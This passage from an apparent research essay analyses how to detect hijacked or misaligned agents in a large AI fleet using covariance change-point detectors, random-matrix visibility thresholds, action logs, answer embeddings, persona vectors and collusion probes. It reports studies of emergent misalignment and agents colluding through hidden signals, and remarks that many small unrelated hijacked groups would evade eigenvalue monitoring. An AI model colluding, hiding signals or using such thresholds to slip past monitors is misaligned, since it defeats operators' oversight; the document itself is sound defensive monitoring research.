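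For two spikes of strengths 3 and 1, the mean of ρ is 2 and the mean of log(1 + ρ) is (1.386 + 0.693)/2 = 1.040. The numerator is 0.960 and the denominator is 2 − 1.099 = 0.901, so K is about 1.07, a loss of 7%. The loss is larger for weaker spikes in the same proportion, with K about 1.20 at strengths 0.3 and 0.1. Both losses are small compared with the loss from estimating the directions.

### Simulated delays, and the largest-eigenvalue chart

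The main alternative is the largest-eigenvalue chart, a Shewhart rule that compares the top eigenvalue of the latest w readings with a limit. The limit is hard to calculate because successive windows share all but one reading, so their eigenvalues are correlated. For ten measurements, a window of 200 and an ARL of 5,000, Xie and colleagues found by simulation that the limit should be 1.63. A formula that ignores the overlap gives 1.74, and one that allows for it gives 1.70.

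Lee and colleagues compared the detectors at an ARL of 5,000. These are the average delays for streams of 20 measurements with two spikes of equal strength:

| Strength of each spike (ρ) | Exact CUSUM | Subspace-CUSUM | Largest-eigenvalue chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52 | 349 | 2,073 |
| 1 | 20 | 107 | 186 |
| 2 | 8 | 63 | 47 |

The running total greatly speeds up the detection of weak spikes. A true top eigenvalue of 1.5 barely shows in a window where noise alone produces about 2.4, so the chart detects the spike only when chance makes a window's top eigenvalue unusually large. Even with the running total, Subspace-CUSUM takes almost seven times as long as the exact CUSUM.

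In the running example, with a single spike of strength 1, the delays were 35 readings for the exact CUSUM, 136 for Subspace-CUSUM and 204 for the chart. At one reading a minute, not knowing the direction lengthens the delay from about half an hour to two and a quarter hours with Subspace-CUSUM. At strength 0.5, the delays were 90, 644 and 2,194 readings, so Subspace-CUSUM would take nearly eleven hours.

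Detectors that must estimate the direction also take longer when each reading contains more measurements. With one spike of strength 0.5, Subspace-CUSUM needed 211 readings to detect the change with five measurements per reading, 303 with ten and 644 with 20. The exact CUSUM, which knows the direction, needed about 90 in each case. This favors pooling a few features over the whole fleet instead of recording every agent, provided the change shows in the pooled features.

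#### The floor under strong changes

At ρ = 2, the order of the last two columns is reversed. Each Subspace-CUSUM alarm comes w readings after the reading that pushed the total over the threshold. These simulations seem to use a window of 50, so when the stream has changed from the start, the delay is at least 51 readings, however large the change is. Of the average delay of 63, the total takes 13 readings to cross the threshold, and the other 50 come from the window. The eigenvalue chart has no such minimum, because a strong spike can push the top eigenvalue over the limit while the window still holds many old readings.

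A shorter window removes most of this disadvantage. For streams of ten measurements with two spikes of strength 2, the recommended window at an ARL of 100,000 is 11 readings, and Lee and colleagues measured a delay of 35. With the longer window and an ARL of only 5,000, Subspace-CUSUM had a delay of 60 and the eigenvalue chart 45. The shorter window therefore made Subspace-CUSUM faster than the chart, with a twentieth as many false alarms. But the operator has to expect a strong change to choose a window this short, since the recommended window for two spikes of strength 0.5 is 102 readings.

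Lee and colleagues also ran Subspace-CUSUM and the eigenvalue chart side by side and stopped at the first alarm from either. To keep the overall ARL at 5,000, they had to raise both thresholds, which made the combination slightly slower than Subspace-CUSUM alone on weak changes and slightly slower than the chart alone on strong ones. This seems worthwhile for a fleet, since nobody knows in advance whether a hijack will cause a weak change or a strong one.

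### When the number of spikes is unknown

Everything so far assumes that the operator knows d, the number of new patterns a change will bring. An operator who doesn't can run one Subspace-CUSUM for each plausible d and act on the first alarm. Ten detectors produce more false alarms than one, so Lee and colleagues gave each of their ten an ARL of 50,000, aiming for 5,000 overall. They ran each method 5,000 times, with 20 measurements, a window of 50 and spikes of strength 1 that appeared after 500 readings.

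| True number of spikes | Detector with the right d | Ten in parallel | Detector fixed at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 102 | 107 | 129 |
| 8 | 68 | 70 | 102 |

The parallel detector took at most about five readings longer to detect the change than the detector with the right d. It also raised fewer false alarms. With three spikes, 185 of its runs ended in an alarm before the change, compared with 429 for the detector with the right d. Detectors for neighbouring values of d tend to raise alarms together, which left the overall ARL nearer 12,000 than 5,000, so less cautious thresholds would probably shorten the delay. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the procedure is optimal.

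They also estimate the number of spikes from whichever detector raises an alarm first. In both tests the most frequent estimate was correct, but it came up in only 18% of the runs with three spikes and 23% of those with eight. With three spikes, the d = 2 detector raised the first alarm almost as often. An operator can rely on this procedure to raise the alarm, but not to count the separate patterns in a fleet.

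### Earthquakes, which have known times

Simulated streams fit the model because they are generated from it. The most informative test on real data comes from seismology, where a catalogue records when each event happened. *Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection for Seismic Tremors* (Xie, Xie and Moustakides, 2019) applies Subspace-CUSUM to two hours of recordings from 13 sensors at Parkfield, California.

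A wave reaches the sensors at different moments, so readings taken at the same instant may show little correlation. The procedure first picks one sensor as a reference and shifts each of the others in time to best match it. It then extracts the top direction from the aligned data, uses it to build a cleaner version of the signal, and aligns the sensors again. It repeats these steps until the shifts stop changing. Xie and colleagues allowed a maximum shift of 0.4 seconds. Aligning agents that obey the same planted text at different times would likewise require some idea of how far apart in time their responses can be.

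The three highest peaks in the running total came at 603.6, 2,127.0 and 6,370.0 seconds, about ten, three and one seconds after small earthquakes catalogued at 594.0, 2,123.7 and 6,369.2 seconds. A series of lower peaks between 2,500 and 3,200 seconds matched a stretch of recorded tremors. The result is encouraging, but these are peak times, not alarm times at a threshold set for a stated ARL. An earthquake also raises the variance at every sensor, which makes it easier to detect than a change that shows only in the correlations.

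### Drone swarms

The swarm tests are the closest this line of work has come to a fleet of agents. In the first, Lee and colleagues simulated 100 agents circling in a plane, a motion known as milling, for 500 seconds (10,001 frames). They centred and rescaled the positions and velocities so that the detector would respond to the swarm's shape rather than its location.

The comparison detector came from *Spectral CUSUM for Online Network Structure Change Detection* (2019). It treats the agents as a network and accumulates evidence that the pattern of links has changed. Both detectors' thresholds were set on the same stretch of steady milling. Subspace-CUSUM raised an alarm at 801.00 seconds and Spectral CUSUM at 801.95 seconds. A third method, applied retrospectively to the recording from 780 to 820 seconds, placed a transition in the same period.

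Three methods agreeing on one transition is some evidence that the swarm changed its behaviour at about that time. However, the data have no labelled change point, so we can't measure how long either detector took. We can also say little about false alarms, because the target ARL was 500 seconds but the steady stretch used for calibration lasted only 100 seconds, and frames a twentieth of a second apart are far from independent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and call the calibration empirical.

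The second test used flight logs from 30 drones that flew outdoors as a flock. Readings were taken five times a second, and each held three position and three velocity coordinates per drone, or 180 numbers in all. The window was 25 readings, or five seconds, and d was 3. Lee and colleagues looked for the moment when the running total had grown most over 25 seconds, rather than raising an alarm at a threshold. They compared that moment with the largest shift in physical summaries such as the flock's radius, its average speed and how well the drones' headings agreed.

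| Flight | Fastest growth of the total (s) | Largest physical change (s) | Difference (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, 4 m/s | 955.0 | 962.2 | −7.2 |
| Circular, 6 m/s | 1,028.2 | 1,036.6 | −8.4 |
| With obstacles, 6 m/s | 918.2 | 509.2 | +409.0 |
| Circular, 8 m/s | 892.4 | 929.4 | −37.0 |

In three of the four flights, the detector responded most strongly within 40 seconds of the largest physical change. One can identify the fastest growth in a flight only after the flight is over, so the negative differences are not early warnings. In the flight with obstacles, the two times are almost seven minutes apart. Lee and colleagues suggest that the flock went through a long disturbance in several stages. That is plausible for drones steering around obstacles, but it is an explanation after the fact. The table would look the same if the detector had missed the first disturbance.

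The settings also favoured large changes. For 180 numbers and three equal spikes, the minimum-window formula allows 25 readings only if each spike has a strength of about 8. A flock reorganising in mid-air may well produce spikes of that size, since the same manoeuvre moves every drone. The drones also had no reason to hide what they were doing.

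## How small a coordinated shift can the detector see?

A manoeuvre that moves every drone in a flock produces a strong spike, but a planted text that reaches a dozen of 1,200 agents produces a weak one that a detector may not be able to tell from noise. Random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of large random matrices, gives the minimum strength at which a spike becomes visible. For a fleet, this threshold can be converted into a minimum number of affected agents.

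### How noise hides a weak spike

Johnstone (2001), in *On the distribution of the largest eigenvalue in principal components analysis*, drew ten readings of ten independent measurements, each with variance 1, so all ten eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix equal 1. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix ranged from 0.003 to 3.07. With so few readings, some directions show much more variance than others by chance, and the top eigenvector is the direction with the most.

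The spread of the sample eigenvalues depends on c = k/w, where k is the number of measurements and w is the number of readings in the window. For pure noise of variance 1, with k and w both large, the eigenvalues fill the range from (1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)². With 20 agents (k = 20) and 50 readings (w = 50), the range is roughly 0.14 to 2.66.

A spike of strength ρ has a true eigenvalue of 1 + ρ. If it is strong enough, it produces a top sample eigenvalue of about

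(1 + ρ)(1 + c/ρ)

The second factor is an upward bias that comes from the noise. As ρ decreases, this value falls towards the upper edge of the noise, (1 + √c)², and meets it exactly when ρ = √c. With any weaker spike, the top sample eigenvalue stays at the edge, as if there were no spike at all. A spike is therefore visible only if

ρ > √(k/w), or equivalently w > k/ρ²

Halving a spike's strength quadruples the window needed to detect it. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved the threshold behind this scaling for complex-valued data and conjectured the same one for real data. Johnstone and Paul (2018) report in *PCA in High Dimensions* that later work settled the real case.

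The estimated direction has a transition too, which Paul (2007) described in *Asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for a large dimensional spiked covariance model*. Let φ again be the angle between the estimate û and the true direction u. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* quotes the limit for large k and w:

cos²φ = (ρ² − c)/(ρ² + cρ) above the threshold, and 0 below it

Below the threshold, û ends up at right angles to u and, as Johnstone and Paul put it, "gives no information" about it. The estimate improves slowly above the threshold. In the running example of 20 agents with ρ = 1, the threshold is 20 readings, and cos²φ is 0.43 at 50 readings and 0.9 at about 380.

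Subspace-CUSUM scores each reading along û, so below the threshold its running total has no reason to climb.

In small fleets the threshold is less sharp than the theory suggests. Lee and colleagues simulated two spikes of strength 0.5 in streams of 5, 10 and 20 measurements. The window seems to have been 50, which would make the thresholds 0.32, 0.45 and 0.63, so the spikes would be below the threshold only in the stream of 20. Subspace-CUSUM's delay rose from 160 readings to 196 and then to 349. As expected, the second increase was much larger, but the detector still found the change long before a false alarm would typically occur.

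### From spike strength to affected agents

Suppose that m of a fleet's k agents come to share a pairwise correlation r, while the others stay independent. Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi (2015), in *Detecting positive correlations in a multivariate sample*, study this case as the "clique model". Each affected agent's score is √r · V + √(1 − r) · Y, where V is a signal common to the group and Y is the agent's own variation. Every score keeps a variance of 1. The top eigenvalue rises to 1 + (m − 1)r, so the spike has strength ρ = (m − 1)r and becomes visible when

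w > k/[(m − 1)r]²

The table applies this to 1,200 agents with r = 0.05. The last column gives the first-order delay at an ARL of 5,000 for the exact CUSUM, which requires knowing the affected group in advance.

| Affected agents | Spike strength ρ | Window needed (readings) | Delay if the group is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.55 | 3,967 | 152 |
| 25 | 1.20 | 833 | 41 |
| 50 | 2.45 | 200 | 14 |
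| 100 | 4.95 | 49 | 5 |
| 600 | 29.95 | 1 or 2 | 1 |

At one reading a minute, a hijack of 50 agents starts to show after three hours and 20 minutes, and a hijack of 12 after almost three days. A shift across half the fleet shows almost immediately. The spike is only beginning to emerge at these times. With 50 affected agents, cos²φ is still 0.22 after 400 readings and 0.54 after 1,000.

The number of affected agents has such a large effect because it is squared in the formula, while fleet size is not. The smallest detectable group therefore grows as the square root of fleet size. With a window of 200 readings, it is about 26 agents in a fleet of 300, 50 in 1,200 and 99 in 4,800, a fall from nearly 9% of the fleet to 2%. As a fleet grows, the detector gets better at detecting an influence that reaches a fixed share of the agents, but worse at detecting one that reaches a fixed number.

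Splitting the monitor by team can help detect small hijacked groups. If an operator watched twelve teams of 100 agents separately, detecting a hijack of 12 agents in one team would require a window of about 330 readings instead of 4,000. But if the hijack reached one agent in each team, no team would contain a correlated pair, and all twelve monitors would miss it.

Baik and colleagues show that the top sample eigenvalue rises above the noise only if at least one spike exceeds the threshold by itself, so the signals of separate groups don't add together. Four groups of 12 agents, each following its own signal, are no easier to detect from the top eigenvalue than one such group, while a single group of 48 would show after about 220 readings. An attacker who wants to stay hidden from this kind of monitoring would do better to run many small, unrelated groups than one large one.

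### What the table assumes

The value r = 0.05 is only an illustration, and the results are sensitive to it. With 50 affected agents, the detector needs a window of 50 readings at r = 0.1 and about 1,250 at r = 0.02.

The calculation also assumes that the agents were independent before the change, that the operator knows the normal variance of every score, and that one reading does not help to predict the next. If successive readings resemble each other, the window has to be longer.

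The assumption that the data are normally distributed is less essential. *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models* (2018) reviews extensions that replace it with conditions on the data's fourth moments (the average fourth power of each measurement). But Johnstone notes that the top eigenvalue of pure noise settles at the upper edge only if the fourth moment is finite. Very bursty measurements, such as those from an agent that makes three tool calls in most minutes and 3,000 in a few, could still produce a large sample eigenvalue without any coordination.

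The table assumes that every reading in the window comes after the change. This holds for Subspace-CUSUM once the change has happened, but a largest-eigenvalue chart uses a window of past readings, and those from before the change dilute the spike. If n of the w readings come after the change, the spike's effective strength is ρn/w. With a window of 1,000 readings, a hijack of 50 agents would become visible after about 450 minutes instead of 200.

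### Using all the eigenvalues

A test that uses all the sample eigenvalues has some power to detect a spike below the threshold, because even a weak spike slightly shifts the eigenvalues other than the largest. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, confirm that tests based on the largest eigenvalue do no better than chance below the threshold. But they call it "overly pessimistic" to conclude, as some researchers did, that no test based on sample eigenvalues could reliably detect such a spike.

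They derive the highest detection probability that any eigenvalue-based test can reach when the noise variance is unknown. For a test with a false-alarm probability of 5%, their formula gives these values:

| Spike strength as a share of the threshold | Best possible detection probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 33% |

So a test can detect a spike below the threshold, but with only one window it performs poorly until the spike is almost at the threshold. It would have to accumulate evidence over many windows to be useful to an operator.

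*A spectral approach for online covariance change point detection* (Bao, Cheong and colleagues, 2026) accumulates evidence in this way. The method estimates one covariance matrix from a stretch of normal data and another from the readings that follow, then multiplies the second by the inverse of the first. It applies a chosen function to each eigenvalue of the product and adds up the results. Each new reading changes this sum a little, and a CUSUM-type total accumulates the changes that normal behaviour doesn't explain. If the average variance changes, the detection delay grows only as log n, where n is the number of historical readings. If the average variance stays the same, as in the running example, the delay grows roughly as √n.

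In the second case, a plain sum of the eigenvalues misses the change completely, while a sum of squares or of log(1 + x) can detect it. In simulations with a target false-alarm probability of 5%, the sum of squares raised false alarms in 12% to 17% of runs under most settings. The sum of log(1 + x) raised them in 4.5% to 9% of runs.

This approach looks less promising for a small hijack. When the average variance doesn't change, the proof requires the average squared eigenvalue to keep differing from its baseline as the number of measurements grows without limit. A spike of fixed strength doesn't meet this condition, because its share of the average shrinks to zero. Every change that Bao and colleagues simulated in their power tests also raised the average variance. Neither their theory nor their simulations show that the method would find 12 coordinated agents among 1,200 if each agent's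 variance stayed the same.

### When only a few agents are involved

If only 12 agents out of 1,200 are involved, most entries of the spike's direction are zero. A detector can therefore look for small correlated groups instead of estimating all 1,200 entries. Arias-Castro and colleagues compare a global test, which combines the correlations of the whole fleet, with a local test, which tries every group of m agents and keeps the most correlated one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the local test does better when both m^1.5/k and m²/(k√w) are small. For 12 agents out of 1,200, the first quantity is 0.03 and the second is smaller still. For 300 agents, the first is over 4, so the global test does better.

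The first-order delay formula gives a rough idea of the possible gain. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 12 agents from 1,200. If an operator could run an exact CUSUM for each set and raise every threshold enough to keep the overall ARL at 5,000, detecting a hijack of 12 agents would take about 1,300 readings, compared with nearly 4,000 just for the spike to emerge from the noise.

Nobody can run 10²⁸ detectors. Arias-Castro and colleagues believe, without proof, that the local test is fundamentally hard to compute. They offer faster substitutes, including one that comes close to the local test's performance when r is constant and the number of readings is on the order of log k. Moen (2024), in *Minimax rates in variance and covariance changepoint testing*, proposes a computable test for a change in covariance that adapts to an unknown noise level and an unknown number of affected measurements.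 He also derives a lower bound that no test can beat, which implies that detection is "very difficult" when the number of measurements is high.

### Knowing where to look

Knowing the direction in advance is the most effective remedy, because the exact CUSUM's delay does not depend on k. In a fleet of 1,200, knowing the group cuts the delay in detecting a shift by 12 agents from almost three days to about two and a half hours.

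An operator will rarely know the exact group but may have a list of plausible ones, such as the agents that read a certain mailbox or use a certain tool. With 1,200 candidate groups and a separate CUSUM for each, keeping the overall ARL at 5,000 requires raising each detector's ARL to six million. The delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, so it increases only from 152 readings to about 280.

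An imperfect list still helps. If the operator watches a group of 24 agents and the hijack affects 12 of them, the squared cosine of the angle between the watched direction and the true one is one half, so the effective spike strength falls from 0.55 to 0.275. The delay rises to about 530 readings, still far shorter than the delay without a list. Watching the average of the whole fleet would keep only 1% of the strength, too little to be useful.

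This seems to me the most practical lesson for a fleet. A planted text spreads through inputs, and the operator often knows which agents share an input, so the operator can often anticipate which agents a hijacking would affect together. Misaligned groups are harder to anticipate, because agents that copy habits from one another may form groups the operator has no record of.

### When the fleet already has spikes

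An ordinary workload already gives a fleet spikes, which an operator can remove by projection. Xie and colleagues apply this to the *switching subspace*, in which a known spike along u₁ gives way to one along an unknown direction u₂. If ψ is the angle between u₁ and u₂, the new spike's strength falls from ρ to

ρ[1 − (u₁ᵀu₂)²] = ρ sin²ψ

The window needed is inversely proportional to the square of the strength, so small angles require a much longer window. At 30 degrees, where a quarter of the strength is left, the window has to be 16 times as long as at full strength.

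In a fleet with a shared workload, the old direction gives roughly equal weight to every agent. If a new influence pushes m of the k agents the same way, the squared cosine of the angle is m/k, so the projection leaves a share of 1 − m/k. A hijack of 50 agents out of 1,200 keeps 96% of its strength, and one of 600 agents keeps half. A hijack that moves all 1,200 agents together disappears completely, although it would have been the easiest to see in a fleet of independent agents. (If it pushes half of them up whenever it pushes the other half down, it is at right angles to the workload and keeps its full strength.)

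Lee and colleagues extend the result to several old and new spikes. If the new spikes are equally strong, the strength of each is multiplied by the squared sine of one of the *principal angles*, which measure how far apart the old and new subspaces are. Any part of the new subspace that lies inside the old one vanishes, so fewer spikes may be visible.

A new direction unrelated to d old ones loses a share of about d/k on average. With ten old patterns among 1,200 agents, the loss is less than 1%. With five old patterns among 20 pooled features, the loss is a quarter, which is a drawback of pooling.

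#### Watching the old direction as well

Projection discards information, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. A second CUSUM can supplement it by detecting a rise in variance along the old direction. Because that direction is known, the delay again does not depend on k. Suppose the ordinary workload gives all 1,200 agents a pairwise correlation of 0.05, and a hijack adds an equal amount of shared variation. The variance along the old direction roughly doubles, and the exact CUSUM needs about 57 readings to detect it. The same would happen if the workload became twice as variable, so an alarm from this detector is harder to interpret.

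*Detecting Spectral Breaks in Spiked Covariance Models* (Dörnemann and Paul, 2024) presents a test for changes in the size of the leading eigenvalues when the directions of their eigenvectors stay the same. The test computes the leading sample eigenvalues from growing portions of a record and compares each with the value expected if nothing had changed. Its result is based on the largest deviation. If the normal sizes are unknown, the test estimates them from a separate set of normal data.

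The spikes must exceed the visibility threshold even in the shortest portion, and the record must contain more readings than measurements. A strong shared workload would easily meet the first condition. But the test analyses a completed record, so it could help an operator confirm a change after an alarm rather than raise the alarm.

#### How long the baseline has to be

Both treatments of the switching subspace assume that the operator knows the old directions exactly. In practice the operator must estimate them from normal data, and an error leaves part of the old spike in the projected stream. The formula for cos²φ shows how much strength remains, which is close to k divided by the number of baseline readings when the old spike is strong.

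With 1,200 agents and 1,200 baseline readings, the leftover has a strength of about 1, nearly twice that of the spike from a hijack of 12 agents, and it is present from the start. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 12,000 baseline readings, or more than eight days at one reading a minute. The same agents must keep running throughout that time, and their ordinary correlations must not change.

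## What would be measured, and do misaligned or hijacked agents move it?

A week of baseline readings is useful only if misbehaving agents produce different readings. An operator can record what the agents do, what they write, or what the model computes internally.

| | Actions | Embeddings of answers | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can collect them | Whoever runs the agents' tools and network | Anyone who can put questions to the agents | Whoever runs the model's weights |
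| What one reading holds | Counts per minute, or a description of each step | Each agent's position, from its answers to set questions | The model's internal state while it writes |
| How often readings arrive | Every few seconds | Every few hours, with a full set of questions | At every token or message |
| Numbers per agent | 40 to 60 | 768 per answer, reduced to about 3 | Thousands, reduced to between 1 and 4 |
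| Main blind spot | Harmful content sent through ordinary actions | Behaviour that the questions don't bring out | States that no known direction captures |

### Actions

Tool calls, network requests and messages are the easiest to record because they pass through software the operator controls, even if the agents run on a closed model that the operator rents.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) turns each step of an agent's work into 43 numbers. Thirty-two summarise the step's text, four measure how uncertain the model was about its words, and seven describe the action: its type, duration, output length and whether it failed. Later versions bring the total to 60 with measures such as the step's similarity to the original task and whether its content fits what the tools returned. Computing them takes under a millisecond per step. Leaving out the uncertainty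 measures made no difference in four sets of runs, so the operator doesn't need the model's token probabilities.

Monitoring a stream like this catches odd behaviour well but false content poorly. When Dubey injected faults into agents that used real tools, the monitor caught 66% to 86% of the agents that drifted from their goal in four of the five datasets with that fault. It caught at most 20% of the agents that had received the wrong document. On an outside benchmark, it flagged 51% of runs in which an agent used excessive privileges and 4% of runs with inaccurate information. A hijacked agent that copies files to a new address would probably show up in such a stream, but a misaligned agent that slants its reports might not.

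The baseline is also specific to one model. A monitor calibrated on Qwen2.5 7B and moved to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same task and tools, had an AUROC of 0.53 and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance.) Recalibrating it on Llama increased the AUROC to 0.89.

These results are for single agents. Recording 60 numbers for each of 1,200 agents would produce vectors of 72,000 numbers. By the visibility threshold, a spike of strength 1 would need a window of 72,000 readings, which takes 50 days at one reading a minute. Pooled counts are therefore the only practical form of this stream for a fleet of that size.

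### Embeddings and the perspective space

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An operator could embed everything the agents write in the course of their work, but the numbers would then mostly follow the subject of the work. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this by asking every agent the same questions. They build what they call the *temporal data kernel perspective space* in four steps:

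1. At each date, every agent answers each question several times, and an embedding model converts each answer into a vector.
2. Averaging the repeated answers to each question gives one table per agent and date, with a row for each question.
3. The distance D between two tables is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The tables may belong to different agents or to the same agent at different dates.
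4. A method called multidimensional scaling gives each table a point z in a space of few dimensions, so that the distances between points match the distances between tables as closely as possible. It minimises the sum of (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − Dᵢⱼ)² over all pairs.

An agent therefore has no position by itself, only one relative to the other agents and dates.

The single-agent test measures how far an agent's point has moved between two dates. To estimate how much movement chance alone would produce, it repeatedly shuffles the agent's answers between the dates and recomputes the two points on the original axes. The group test compares two clouds of points using the energy distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It estimates the chance level by randomly swapping each agent's two dates.

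In simulations, both tests had close to the power of a test given the hidden structure of the data. The group test's false positive rate stayed near the 5% target, while the single-agent test's was 5% to 10%. At that rate, each comparison would flag 60 to 120 healthy agents in a fleet of 1,200. A variant that splits the answers into separate sets comes close to the 5% target but has somewhat less power.

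Bridgeford and Helm also applied the tests to 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. All the agents ran on Ministral 8B but could consult different tweets. At 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, each agent answered 100 questions on public health, 100 on general politics and 100 on candy and chocolate, 25 times each. Nobody knows when each agent actually changed, so they used the COVID-19 pandemic as the known event. Shifts in the public-health answers were larger the closer they came to the first two years of the pandemic (rank correlation 0.51, p = 0.014). The correlation was 0.34 for politics, which was not statistically significant, and 0.01 for candy.

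The monitor can detect only changes that affect the answers to its questions. A fleet hijacked to leak files may answer questions about chocolate exactly as before, and perhaps questions about public health too. The tests also treat each answer as independent of earlier conversation. If an agent was hijacked by a document it has just read, the questions would have to go to that running agent, with the document still in its context, because a fresh copy would answer normally.

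Readings are also slow to produce. Generating all 99 agents' answers on one topic at one date took about three hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. At that pace, the 136 readings that Subspace-CUSUM needed in the 20-agent example would take 17 days. Producing one reading a minute would require about 180 of these chips, or fewer with a shorter list of questions.

Both tests compare two dates, so they say nothing about whether the agents move together from one date to the next. The energy distance does react if the agents bunch together or spread apart, but that is variation between agents at one date rather than covariance over time. (The control charts of Helm and colleagues extend the same space to continuous monitoring.)

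### Directions inside the model

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes each token. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, passes 5,120 of them from each layer to the next. Recording a whole layer for 1,200 agents would give vectors of about six million numbers. Monitoring activations is therefore workable only if misbehaviour lies along a few known directions, and there is good evidence that some of it does.

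In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations from up to 1,200 replies per role to get a *persona vector* for each. Between 4 and 19 directions explained 70% of the variance between roles. The main direction ran from fantastical characters to the models' usual helpful assistant. When a role had moved a model away from the assistant end, the model was more likely to give harmful answers on the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

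But harmless conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI also moved the models along this axis, away from the assistant end, while coding and writing did not. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position. If many agents received similar requests at the same time, their positions would move together even if none were misaligned or hijacked.

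Some directions are also hard to find in a model that behaves well. Zeng (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, looked for persona vectors for 53 traits in two open-weight models. The standard method failed for "evil", but a vector from a fine-tuned variant worked. An operator may therefore need a copy of the model deliberately trained to misbehave to find the directions to monitor.

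#### Models that became misaligned

The best evidence for a common direction comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on narrow bad advice makes it misbehave on unrelated topics. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied three versions of Qwen2.5-14B, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme sports. Training shifted their activations in nearly the same direction. The measure of how much the shifts had in common was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random modifications of the same kind.

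Nadaf also extracted a small persona subspace from the original model, before any harmful training. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, removing it from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misbehaviour. The subspace seems central to how this misalignment forms, but a monitor that tracks only this subspace might miss some of the later misbehaviour.

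*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) found a similar pattern in the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the same three kinds of advice. They defined each model's misalignment direction as the difference between its average activations on misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. At the layer they chose, training raised the cosine similarity with that direction by only 0.07 to 0.09, but it rose on all ten test prompts in every model. Of the five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most in each model, three were the same across all three models.

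The 2026 paper *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* proposes monitoring a subspace for this kind of drift. It reports that ten directions hold 60% to 70% of the information in the activations of misaligned answers. That figure covers only misaligned answers, and activations from normal answers may be just as concentrated.

A principal subspace of a fleet is a pattern across agents over time, whereas a direction shared by several models is a pattern across the thousands of numbers inside each model. Two misaligned agents may shift along the same internal direction at unrelated moments, which leaves the covariance between them at zero. The operator can still use the internal direction to choose which few numbers to record from each agent.

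### Probes for collusion and planted instructions

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and returns a score. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had secret instructions to collude, then combined the scores within each group. They tested the probes on a task not used in training, a blackjack game in which agents passed hidden signals through public messages. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in each of four open-weight models. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 colluding games even with examples. The probes transferred only partly to settings where collusion arose without instructions.

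Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, showed that such scores can be misleading. In earlier tests, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They ran 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, mostly with Qwen3-14B, and included agents that received the instruction but refused it. A probe trained the earlier way could not separate colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). They also trained a probe with refusers among its examples. It separated the two groups (AUROC 1.00), but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model read.

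A probe for the agent's own choice did better on that last test. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same prompt, let each decide whether to collude, and trained a probe to separate colluders from refusers. With the instruction removed, the probe still separated them with an AUROC of 0.73. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the strongest version detected 45% of collusion attempts.

The same problem affects probes for other misbehaviour. Mohsin and Rahman cite Kumar, who found that deception probes responded to a deceptive prompt whether or not the model deceived anyone. They also cite Kale and Vishwanath, who found that probes for injected instructions mainly detect that an injection is present.

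This is less of a drawback for an operator worried about hijacking, who wants to find a planted instruction hidden in one of a thousand documents. The best probe usually raised the alarm in the round in which the instruction arrived. But it also flagged 59% of the runs in which instructed agents never acted on the instruction, so a text that the whole fleet had read and ignored might look much like a successful hijack. Misalignment may involve no instruction to detect. On examples of emergent collusion, the probe performed at chance, while a simple count of words reached 0.89 because the agents had colluded openly.

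### A shifted mean or a higher covariance

Most of these experiments show that misbehaviour shifts an average. For example, Haseeb and Tahir's direction is the difference between two averages, and Rose and colleagues' simplest model of a colluder's probe score is a normal distribution with a shifted mean. These results don't imply that the agents' measurements begin to rise and fall together.

Suppose a monitor receives one standardised probe score from each agent, and the agents are independent. A hijack then raises the average score of each of m agents by δ standard deviations and keeps it there, without otherwise changing the distribution of scores.

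Subspace-CUSUM would still respond. It doesn't subtract the window's own mean, so a lasting shift appears as a spike of strength mδ². But the signal disappears if the operator keeps subtracting a recent average.

A CUSUM on the mean handles this case better. If the operator knows which group is affected, the average log-likelihood ratio after the change is mδ²/2 per reading. For mδ² = 1 and an ARL of 5,000, the first-order delay is 17 readings, compared with 56 for a true covariance spike of strength 1. If the group is unknown, the operator can still use the fact that misbehaviour should push the score up. If the scores of 50 agents in a fleet of 1,200 rise by 0.22 standard deviations, a CUSUM on the fleet's average score would need about 170 readings to detect the change, while the corresponding spike only begins to emerge from the noise after about 200.

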